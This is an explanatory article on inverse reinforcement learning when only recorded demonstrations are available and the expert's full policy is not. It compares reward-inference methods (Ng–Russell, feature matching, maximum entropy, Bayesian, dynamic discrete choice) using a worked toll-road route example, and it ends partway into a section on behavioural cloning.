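# Inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations when the expert's policy is not available

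## What a recorded demonstration shows of an expert's policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use records of what a skilled person did to infer what that person was trying to achieve. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from helicopter flight and boat sailing to predicting taxi routes. Much of the difficulty is that the records show only what a driver or a doctor did on particular days. Nobody, including the driver or the doctor, has the full rule for what she would do in every situation.

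### Basic terms

Researchers usually describe such behaviour as a Markov decision process, a model in which someone makes a series of choices, each affecting the situation in which she makes the next. For a woman driving on a highway, the *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including her lane, her speed and the distance to the car in front. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as braking or moving one lane to the left. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. If she brakes, the gap ahead will most likely widen, though the car in front may brake too. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every possible state. One recorded sequence of her states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the fixed, finite set of trajectories from which a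 system learns is the *record*.

What she is after goes into the *reward function*, a number for each state or action that says how good it is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a highway driver as trading off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. They measure each of these as a feature, give each feature a weight, and take the weighted sum as the reward of a state. The driver cares about the whole trip, so the rewards add up over time, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The value of a policy is the average, over all the trips it could produce, of

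R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of a collision now; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, which a planner can then maximise. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy that reproduces the recorded action for each example input, without using a reward function.

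Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward that best explains the expert's policy, "if given", or the demonstrated trajectories if it is not.

### Three kinds of access to an expert

If the expert is a computer program acting in a small environment, a researcher can obtain the whole policy by recording the program's action for every state.

In other projects the expert is available to answer questions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method called DAgger, in which a system learns from ordinary demonstrations and then acts by itself. The expert labels each state the system reached with the action she would have taken there, and the system learns again from the original data and the new pairs together. This extra labelling is needed because the system's own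 actions change which states it meets next, and the expert's demonstrations may not include those states. One of the paper's tests used a human expert in a 3D racing game, Super Tux Kart. Another, in Super Mario Bros., used a near-optimal planner as the expert, and such software can answer thousands of queries cheaply. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner instead queries the expert to infer a reward, and chooses where to explore by combining its uncertainty about the expert with its uncertainty about the environment.

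In other cases, only a fixed record exists. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) describes the most common scenario as one where the expert provides a single dataset and nobody can collect more. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes real-world applications similarly, except that the learner may explore the environment. Neither paper counts applications, so "most" is the judgement of people who work in the field. The difference between the papers matters because a learner can have access to the environment without having access to the expert. For example, a learner may be free to try every street in town and still have no way to find out what a particular driver would do on any of them.

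### Why human experts leave only a record

A person cannot write her policy down. Adams, an engineer at Virginia Tech who has surveyed the field, notes that a developer who codes a policy by hand must anticipate every future state and know the correct action in it. If twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a traffic situation, a table listing the action for each situation has 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million, and a description of real traffic also needs distances and speeds. Abbeel and Ng remark that it is much easier to show a young adult how to drive than to state the reward function behind good driving.

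Questioning the expert also takes a lot of time and money. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, count the expense and time of obtaining demonstrations as a significant concern, and asking for corrections adds to both. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator ran at ten steps a second, so two minutes of driving produced 1,200 samples. An expert who spent ten seconds reviewing each sample would need more than three hours. Gammelli and colleagues also describe methods that call on the expert only when the system's confidence falls below a set threshold. These methods take less of the expert's time, but she still has to be available. Her answers may also be unreliable, because what a driver sitting at a desk thinks she would do in a skid may differ from what she would actually do.

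The last obstacle is the expert's skill, since much of driving well is staying out of trouble. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that methods that copy the expert may have difficulty learning a good policy in the parts of the state space the expert tends to avoid, because samples there are sparse. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Boularias, Kober and Peters, starts from the problem of having examples that cover only a small part of a large state space. These gaps matter more when the learner is less skilled than the expert, because it will skid more often and have few recorded skids to learn from.

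Even the trips that did take place can be recorded incompletely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) uses road trajectories that have gaps because vehicles' GPS signals are intermittent.

### The known policy and the sampled trajectories as separate problems

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) already distinguished between knowing the expert's policy and having only demonstrations of it. Of their three algorithms, two require the entire policy. One of these handles a finite set of states, with the reward as a table, and the other handles a possibly infinite set, with the reward as a weighted sum of chosen functions. The third is for what they call "the more realistic case", in which the learner knows the policy only through a finite set of observed trajectories.

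The mathematics shows why these are different problems. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, restates Ng and Russell's condition for a known policy in a finite world. The policy is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here P* is the table of probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, P_a is the same table for the alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state for someone who follows the expert's policy from there onwards. Multiplying it by P* − P_a gives the difference in average value between the states the expert's action leads to and those the alternative leads to. So the formula means that switching to another action for one step never increases the expected value. With S states and A actions, there are S × (A − 1) inequalities,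 and the candidate rewards are those that satisfy all of them.

Each of those inequalities depends on the policy. If the expert's action in one state is missing, the corresponding row of P* is unknown. Without that row, one cannot compute the state's value from the formula, or compare the expert's choice elsewhere with an alternative that leads to that state.

Sampled trajectories are not enough to write out the list of inequalities. Ng and Russell's third algorithm instead uses them to estimate the value of the expert's policy, then searches for a reward under which that value is higher than those of other policies the computer generates for comparison. This is weaker evidence, because it is an average over some trajectories rather than a record of the right action in each state. Alexander calls the sampled case the more common one in applied work, especially with human experts. Methods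 were slow to address it. As late as 2022, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* said that most existing algorithms assumed known dynamics and that some also assumed a known expert policy.

Arora and Doshi motivate inverse reinforcement learning by arguing that recordings of an expert's behavior are easier to obtain than the expert's complete policy. Their example is a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway. To program it directly, someone would need a mapping from states to actions for all contingencies, including every speed, every gap, and every way the driver already on the freeway might respond. They write that acquiring such a complete policy is "usually infeasible". But NGSIM, a dataset of vehicle trajectories from real traffic, contains recordings of merging cars and the cars around them, and a system might learn the safety and speed preferences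 of a typical driver on the ramp from these.

Arora and Doshi assert the infeasibility without measuring it, but the size of the table makes it hard to dispute. Their example leaves open how much of the policy the trajectories can replace. Each merging trajectory shows one driver, one gap and one outcome. The data don't show what she would have done if the gap had closed half a second earlier.

### A road map with a blank entry

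A much smaller example can show every entry of the policy at once. A driver travels from home to a goal through either junction A or junction B. The route through A takes 20 minutes and costs one toll. Driving from home to B takes 12 minutes, and from there she can take a toll link that takes 10 minutes or a free lane that takes 18. The toll is the same everywhere, the times never vary, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so the minutes can be added.

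| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Recorded trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, A, goal | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Home, B, toll link, goal | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Home, B, free lane, goal | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The record holds ten trips, all of them via A. A policy needs an entry for each place where the driver has to act, and the ten trips fill the table like this:

| State | Possible actions | Times recorded | Entry in the policy |
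|---|---|---|---|
| Home | road to A, road to B | 10 and 0 | road to A |
| A | road to the goal | 10 | road to the goal |
| B | toll link, free lane | 0 and 0 | blank |

The entry for A is filled only trivially, because only one road leads out of A. The ten trips therefore contain only one real decision, the one at home, repeated ten times.

Suppose the road to A closes. The recorded action for home is no longer possible, and the car must take the road to B. It arrives twelve minutes later and can take either the toll link, which is eight minutes faster, or the free lane, which avoids the toll. The driver would presumably know which to choose, and if she were available, asking her once would supply the missing entry. The record contains no action of hers at B, so a system that has only the record must base its choice on something other than her actions there.

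One possibility is to choose actions at random in states where the expert was not observed. Abbeel and Ng's experiments included a baseline that did this, and that repeated the expert's action in states where she had been observed. At B, this baseline takes the toll link half the time and the free lane the other half, for an average of 26 minutes and half a toll, which is not a plausible description of the driver.

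A neural network trained on the ten trips would also produce an action at B, because it produces one for any input. That action would depend on which of the places she visited the network had learned to treat as similar to B. Gammelli and colleagues use a similar city-driving example, in which a cloned driver has learned to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never reached. Inverse reinforcement learning would instead use her choice at home to estimate how she trades minutes against tolls, then plan from B with that estimate.

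The map gives the travel times on both roads out of B, so the dynamics are known even where the policy is unknown. Ten trips via A contain no information about how long the free lane takes, so a system that had only the trips would have to learn that too.

### States never visited and states with too few samples

The blank at B is easy to spot, but the filled entry at home also has a weakness when the policy is a set of probabilities. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual estimate of an action's probability in a state, which is the number of times the expert took that action there divided by the number of times she was observed there. If she was never observed in that state, each of the A available actions gets probability 1/A.

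At B, this rule gives each road a probability of one half. The estimates would be the same for a driver who had been through B hundreds of times and had no preference, so anyone who uses them has to keep the counts with them.

She took the road to A on all ten trips from home, so the rule gives that road a probability of 1. But if she actually takes it on 90% of mornings, and each morning's choice is independent of the others, she would still take it ten mornings in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Even a driver who goes via B on a quarter of her mornings would produce this record more than one time in twenty. Ten trips are therefore enough to conclude that she favours A, but too few to estimate how strongly.

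More recordings help estimate the entry at home. A hundred trips, all via A, would be strong evidence that she goes via B on no more than about 3% of mornings. But if she never goes via B, no number of these trips would help estimate the entry for B. That entry needs a different kind of data, such as her answer to a question about it or a recording from a morning when the road to A is closed.

The sampling problem disappears if we assume that the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. One visit to a state is then enough to show what the expert does there. *Offline Inverse RL* describes its common scenario with this kind of expert. The assumption is harmless for a route planner but doubtful for a person, and it doesn't help with B in either case.

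Coverage, the share of relevant states and actions that appear in the record, also depends on how predictable the environment is. Abbeel and Ng tested their imitation algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid where 30% of moves failed and sent the traveller in a random direction. They also started trips from random squares. An expert in that environment is often knocked off her path, so the record includes how she gets back. The record of a commuter who leaves from the same house every day and travels on reliable roads shows much less of her policy.

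One gap can also turn into the other. Suppose that the driver goes via B on one morning in a hundred. Ten recorded trips will then miss B about 90% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 trips for a 95% chance of recording at least one visit. The first visit fills the blank entry for B with a single observation. The counting rule then assigns a probability of 1 to whichever road she took from B that day.

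## The case for inferring the reward

Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning would fill the blank at B with the help of the choice the driver made at home.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir restate his definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner is given measurements of a person's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the person could sense, and a model of the environment. In 2000, Ng and Russell made what became the usual argument for inferring the reward, which is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in The Gradient). Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase in 2004 and wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning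 rests on this presupposition.

### Why a reward might be shorter and travel better

In the earlier traffic example, twenty yes-or-no facts describe the situation, so a policy table has about a million rows, while a reward that gives each fact its own weight has twenty numbers. To support the idea that a reward can be simpler than a policy, Abbeel and Ng cite research on movement, where simple, usually hand-written rewards are often enough to explain complicated behaviour. For example, a reward for keeping motion as smooth as possible explains how primates move their limbs.

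A reward function does not always have a shorter description than a policy. Abbeel and Ng note that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward function if every state-action pair has its own feature. Such a sum has as many weights as a full table of action probabilities has entries. The reward's description is shorter only if a few features capture most of what the expert cares about, which is an assumption about the task.

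Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point about transfer. Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after the change. For example, a rule to brake thirty metres from the car ahead, suited to a dry road, is wrong on a wet one, but the driver dislikes collisions just as much on both.

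Neither a policy nor a reward covers unrecorded states by itself. Planning extends a reward to them if two requirements are met. First, the reward must have a value in the new state. A table of rewards filled in from recorded states has none there, but a reward built from features does, as long as the features can be measured. Features therefore make it possible to transfer a learned reward between scenarios that share them, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes. Second, the planner must know the dynamics from that state onwards, so that it can compare the possible actions by the rewards that follow and choose the best. A reward is thus a short description of a task partly because the dynamics contain the rest of the information.

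Even a short reward function can be hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng report that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They say in a footnote that the true reward is often easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but it must be given to a computer as a numerical function of lanes, speeds and distances. They believe, based on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry, that this difficulty is a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning for many problems. In practice, they write, people often adjust a reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want.

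Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic, and −1 for one that increases it. This reward covers matching the traffic's speed, but not merging at a safe distance behind one car and not too close in front of the next. The designer has to balance each addition to the reward against all the existing parts.

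### Solving the road map

On the driver's map, the only unknown in the reward is t, the number of minutes the toll is worth to her. Her usual route through A counts as 20 + t minutes. The route through B counts as 22 + t minutes by the toll link and 30 by the free lane.

If she always takes the route that is best for her, choosing A over the free route gives

20 + t < 30, so t < 10.

Her preference for A over the toll link adds no information about how she weighs tolls against time, because both routes have the same toll and A is two minutes faster.

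Now the road to A closes and the car arrives at B. From there the toll link costs 10 + t and the free lane costs 18, so the link is better for her if t is below 8. Her trips via A show only that t is below 10, so predicting her choice requires an assumption about how likely each value of t was before those trips were observed. If every value from 0 to 20 was equally likely, the trips leave every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, and the toll link is her better choice with probability 0.8.

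| Evidence | Possible values of t | Probability that the link is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| No trips | 0 to 20 | 0.4 |
| Trips via A | 0 to 10 | 0.8 |
| Trips via A, and one elsewhere on which she pays the toll to save 6 minutes | 0 to 6 | 1 |
| Trips via A, and one elsewhere on which she declines the toll although it would save 9 minutes | 9 to 10 | 0 |

Neither of the extra trips in the table passes near B, but each shows what she would choose there because it involves the same trade between minutes and tolls. This is the strongest argument for inferring a reward, since ten thousand more trips via A would leave the probability at 0.8, while one informative trip in another part of town moves it to 1 or 0.

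The 0.8 depends on the starting assumption. Someone who began by assuming that any toll was worth at least 5 minutes to her would be left with values from 5 to 10 and a probability of 0.6.

It also depends on the map, because the dynamics are needed both to interpret her choice at home and to plan from B. Suppose the free lane really took 12 minutes. Her choice of A would then show that t is below 4, and the link would be better at B only if t were below 2, which brings the probability down to 0.5. This dependence is useful when the environment changes after the recording. If roadworks add five minutes to the free lane, the link is better for every t below 13, so the old trips via A are now enough to settle the choice.

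### Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to infer a reward with one unknown weight. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories handles many unknown weights, and it compares the expert with a growing set of candidate policies.

It starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights:

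V = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + α_dV_d

Here V₁ is the average discounted total of the first feature over a trajectory, V₂ is the same average for the second feature, and so on. These averages don't depend on the weights, so the computer can estimate them once from the recorded trajectories and reuse them for any weights it tries. It also estimates them for a first candidate, a random policy, by running that policy in the environment or in a simulator.

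Next comes a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation in which everything is a sum of weighted terms. It looks for weights between −1 and 1 that put the expert's value as far as possible above the values of the candidates. For each candidate, let x be the expert's value minus the candidate's. The programme maximises the total of

p(x) = x if x is at least 0, and 2x if x is negative.

The doubled penalty discourages weights under which some candidate beats the expert. Suppose one set of weights puts the expert 3 points ahead of one candidate and 2 behind another. Its score is 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, which is worse than the 0.5 scored by weights that put her half a point ahead of the first and level with the second. Banning negative differences entirely would sometimes leave only the useless solution of setting every weight to zero, because the features may be too crude for any other weights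 to put the expert level with or ahead of every candidate.

A standard reinforcement learning method then finds the best policy for the new weights. The algorithm adds this policy to the candidates, estimates its feature totals, and runs the programme again with one more comparison. The loop ends after a large number of rounds, or when someone is satisfied with the result.

On the road map the features are minutes and tolls. Suppose the first candidate takes the free lane. The expert's route has ten fewer minutes and one more toll, so the programme sets the weight on minutes to −1 and the weight on tolls to +1. The expert's route, through A, then scores −19, the toll link −21 and the free lane −30. Her route is already the best, so further rounds change nothing. These weights fit all ten trips, but they imply that the driver enjoys paying tolls. A designer could rule this out by requiring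 the weight on tolls to be negative or zero, but would be relying on knowledge that the trips don't provide.

A computer science course at Brown University (2024) teaches the algorithm as an important first step that was "not very practical/efficient".

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng changed the goal from recovering the expert's unknown reward to finding a policy that is as good as hers under that reward. Their algorithm can succeed without finding the reward.

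They assume that each of k features takes values between 0 and 1, that the true reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum of the features φ of a state, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

This is a list of k numbers, and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Writing μ_E for the expert's list, the difference in value between some other policy and the expert's is

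|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. If the two lists are within ε of each other, the values are within ε too, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm therefore needs only the k feature expectations, which are averages it can estimate from the demonstrations without the expert's policy. Two policies may take different actions in thousands of states and still have the same feature expectations, in which case every reward in this family gives them the same expected value.

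The loop runs as follows.

1. Pick a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights and its feature expectations, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 separates the expert's point μ_E from the candidates' points with the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces this optimisation with a geometric projection.

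When the loop stops, for any weights, including the true ones, at least one of the policies comes within ε of the expert, but nobody knows which policy that is under the true weights. A person can choose one after examining at most k + 1 candidates. Another option is to draw a policy at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

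The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

If the feature expectations come from m recorded trajectories, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ provided that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Neither formula depends on the number of states, which matters a great deal when the demonstrations cover few of them. However, the formulas are conservative. With 64 features, a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence, the second formula requires about 100,000 trajectories. The number of states also still affects the amount of computation, because each round involves solving a planning problem over all of them.

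If a weighted sum of the features only approximates the true reward, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation.

The argument for transfer goes further than the theorem. The theorem covers only policies in the environment where the expert was driving, on trips that begin as hers did, and Abbeel and Ng say plainly that it makes no guarantee about the weights. On the road map, this matters once the road to A closes. Suppose the toll is worth 9 minutes to the driver. Counting the toll as time, the route through A takes 29 minutes and the best route through B takes 30, so she prefers A. From B, the free lane takes 18 minutes and the toll link 19, so there she would take the free lane. Her recorded trips average 20 minutes and one toll. With A closed, a planner that stayed as close as possible to those totals would choose the toll link, which makes the whole trip 22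 minutes with one toll, over the free lane, which makes it 30 minutes with none. Matching her totals is enough while her own route is open, but once it closes the planner needs the value of t to choose as she would.

### What the first experiments found

Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. Each region was one feature, and on average about six of them carried a reward. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few recorded trajectories, far fewer than any rival method needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried rewards.

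The baseline that repeated the expert's recorded actions, and moved at random elsewhere, performed poorly until the record included most of the squares it would meet. Two other baselines learned one rule of action for each region. They did better at first, because a few visits to a region were enough to learn its rule, but they never reached the expert's level. One rule is too coarse for the 256 squares in a region, because the best move often differs between them.

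The grid favoured reward inference in two ways. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features given to the algorithm, and the planner had the true probabilities of every move, which a method that copies actions did not use. Abbeel and Ng explain that they wanted to know how many demonstrations a learner needs, and did not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. Their result therefore shows how well a learner can do with a few trajectories when the dynamics are already known.

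The second experiment used a simulated highway on which the car always drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic. Five of the fifteen features described the car's position, including off the road on either side, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

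| Style | Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| | Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | Collision | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| | Middle lane | 0.4667 | 0.3196 | 0.0487 |
| Middle lane: stay there and ignore other cars | Collision | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |
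| | Middle lane | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.8126 |

The figures for the five positions add up to 1, so they are probably shares of the driving time. The nice driver closely matches its demonstrator. The nasty one hits cars at about the demonstrator's rate but spends 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%. The weights are mostly sensible, although the method doesn't guarantee this. The collision weight is negative for the nice driver, strongly positive for the nasty one, and close to zero for the driver who ignores other cars. No true reward existed for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could only report that the algorithm reproduced each of them qualitatively.

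The nasty driver also makes a point about the method's aims. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers what the demonstrator was after, good or bad.

### Maximum entropy: a probability for every route

Real drivers vary their routes more than the one with ten identical trips. Suppose her record instead had seven trips via A, two by the toll link and one by the free lane. No value of the toll makes the link her best route from home, because A has the same toll and is two minutes faster. If she always chose the best route, she could not have made the two trips by the link.

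Matching feature expectations still works despite this, but it doesn't determine which mixture of policies to use. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that when the recorded behaviour is suboptimal, many different mixtures match the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues, who were modelling taxi drivers' routes, chose the probability distribution over whole routes that has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those that match the recorded totals. Any other distribution with the same totals would favour some routes without support from the record.

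Where the dynamics are certain, as on a road map, the distribution is

P(route) = e^(θ·f) / Z,

where f is the list of the route's feature totals, θ the list of reward weights, and Z the sum of e^(θ·f) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward. A poor route is unlikely but never impossible.

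To fit the weights, the computer makes the recorded routes as probable as it can. The direction in which to adjust the weights turns out to be

(average feature totals in the record) − (average feature totals that the current weights predict).

The untidy record averages 21.4 minutes and 0.9 tolls. With all weights at zero, the three routes are equally likely, which predicts averages of 24 minutes and 0.67 tolls. The first adjustment makes minutes unattractive and tolls slightly attractive, since she pays tolls more often than a random driver would. Later adjustments reverse the effect on tolls, because by then the growing dislike of minutes would by itself send her onto toll roads too often. The adjustments stop when the predicted averages equal the recorded ones. This meets the condition in Abbeel and Ng's inequality, so their guarantee applies here too.

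For this record, the fit gives weights of about −0.63 per minute and −4.32 per toll, so one toll counts as much as 6.9 minutes of travel. At B, these weights give the toll link a probability of two thirds, which matches its share of the recorded trips there. The weights are also useful for predicting choices when conditions change. If roadworks add four minutes to the free lane, the same weights give the toll link a probability of 96%, while a table of recorded frequencies would leave it at two thirds.

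Real maps have too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the possible end points, adding up the exponentiated rewards of everything that can follow each action. This gives a probability for each action, which the algorithm uses to work forwards from the start and find how often the driver would visit each state. If the dynamics are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each route's probability by the chances of the moves it contains. This approximation assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced approximate versions of the algorithm with an exact one and found that the exact version learned rewards better.

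### Bayesian inference: a probability for every reward

The 0.8 for the toll link came from Bayesian reasoning with a driver who never errs. Ramachandran and Amir had already relaxed that assumption. In their model, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

e^(αQ*(s, a, R)),

where Q*(s, a, R) is the value, under reward R, of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for the energies of particles. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. At α = 0 she acts at random, and as α grows she approaches perfection. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded actions, and then by a prior probability for R, gives the relative probability of each reward function after seeing the record.

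Suppose α is 1 per minute, so that the driver takes a route that is better by two minutes on 88% of mornings, and t is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. After one trip via A, the probability that the link is better for her at B is 77%. After ten such trips, it is 93%. With a driver who never errs, it was 80% after the first trip, and the other nine added nothing. Repeated trips are informative when the driver can make mistakes. If the toll were worth 9 minutes to her, the best route through B would be one minute worse than A, and she would probably have gone that way on two or three of the ten mornings.

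A planner must choose one action at B even if many rewards remain possible. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average of the possible rewards has the smallest expected loss. For the driver who never errs, t averages 5, so the planner compares 15 minutes for the link with 18 for the free lane and takes the link. The link is the wrong choice if t lies between 8 and 10, but the expected loss from taking it is 0.2 minutes, compared with 3.2 for the free lane.

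The prior can also supply knowledge that the record lacks. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, and another for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. They tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed expert. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards from both experts' records more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The recovered rewards could be checked against the true ones because the problems were artificial, but a real driver's true rewards are unknown.

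Both approaches suit inconsistent people because they give every recorded action some probability under every reward. A few careless actions therefore shift the estimate slightly, whereas assuming strict optimality would rule out the correct reward. Both also assume that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, which fits lapses of attention better than settled bad habits.

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, while models like Ramachandran and Amir's assign them action by action. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points, where one road leads straight there and another forks into two on the way. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. An action-by-action model splits the probability equally at the first junction and again at the fork, so the direct road gets half and the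 other two paths get a quarter each. On the return journey the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities can change, which Ziebart and colleagues consider a defect.

The maximum entropy answer also has an odd consequence. If the two forking paths differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would call them one route. But counting them as two raises the predicted share of drivers who go that way from a half to two thirds.

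### The economists' two-step route

Economists have been solving a version of this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In a classic 1987 application, John Rust modelled the decision of when to replace bus engines. The economists' model assumes that people choose optimally, but for reasons the researcher can only partly see. Each action has a reward, a value for what follows, and a random term that the person can see but the researcher can't, such as a bad feeling about the motorway that morning. Under a standard assumption about how the random terms vary, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) observe in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same choice rule.

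The straightforward way to fit such a model is to guess a reward, solve the whole planning problem, compare the predicted choices with the recorded ones, and guess again. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the repeated planning. Under the exponential rule, the probabilities of two actions in the same state reveal the difference between their values:

log P(a) − log P(b) = Q(a) − Q(b)

A researcher can estimate the probability that people take each action in each state, and then infer the reward from those probabilities.

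The untidy record of seven, two and one trips shows how. Let m be the reward lost per minute of travel and c the reward lost by paying the toll. At B she took the link twice and the free lane once. The link saves eight minutes but has a toll, so 8m − c = log 2. At home, the value of going to B depends on what she will do there, and calculating it would normally require planning. Here the recorded frequencies are enough, because the value of being at B equals the value of taking the link minus the logarithm of the link's probability, two thirds. A is two minutes faster than the link, and she took A on seven trips and B on three, so 2m − log(3/2) = log(7/3). Solving the two equations gives m = 0.63 and c = 4.32, the same as in the maximum entropy fit, without any planning.

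Economists also want to know how far off such estimates might be. Their classical methods give valid confidence intervals only if the researcher has chosen the right formula for the reward. Flexible methods such as neural networks don't need the formula, but they generally don't provide valid intervals. Their accuracy comes partly from smoothing the data, which introduces bias that can shrink more slowly than the random error with more data. When that happens, an interval that accounts only for the random error will miss the true value too often.

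van der Laan and colleagues worked out a correction. Their estimator starts with the answer that the fitted choice probabilities and dynamics give, then adds a term, computed from separate data, that cancels the largest part of the bias. What remains involves products and squares of the separate estimation errors, so it becomes negligible even if each of these shrinks fairly slowly. They prove that under their conditions a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time as the record grows.

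The quantities with these intervals include the value of a policy and the value a person would get if she lost one of her options and chose again from the rest, as she would if the road to A closed.

Van der Laan and colleagues use the logarithm of the choice probability as a stand-in for the reward. Many rewards are compatible with the same choices, but under the exponential rule they differ from this stand-in only by terms that cancel over a trip, except for one that depends on the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect comparisons between policies. The other terms cancel only under the dynamics and discount factor that the expert faced. Comparing policies under different dynamics, which is the benefit claimed in the argument for transfer, requires an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one reference action in every state.

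They also assume that every action has at least a minimum probability in every state, and that the record covers the whole state space. The driver's original ten trips meet neither assumption. At home, the estimated probability of going to B is zero, which has no logarithm, and the trips include no choices at B from which to estimate probabilities there. A researcher could train a classifier on choices at other junctions and use it to estimate the probabilities at B. That would be behavioural cloning, and the reward inferred at B would be only as good as the classifier's predictions there.

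## The case for copying the expert's actions

If a researcher has to train a classifier on the driver's choices before inferring her reward, they could simply use that classifier to drive the car. This is behavioural cloning. It needs only the record of her choices and a supervised learning method, and it requires no knowledge of the dynamics, no planning and no assumption about what she wants. She doesn't have to be good at the task, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expert's policy in their analysis need not be optimal.

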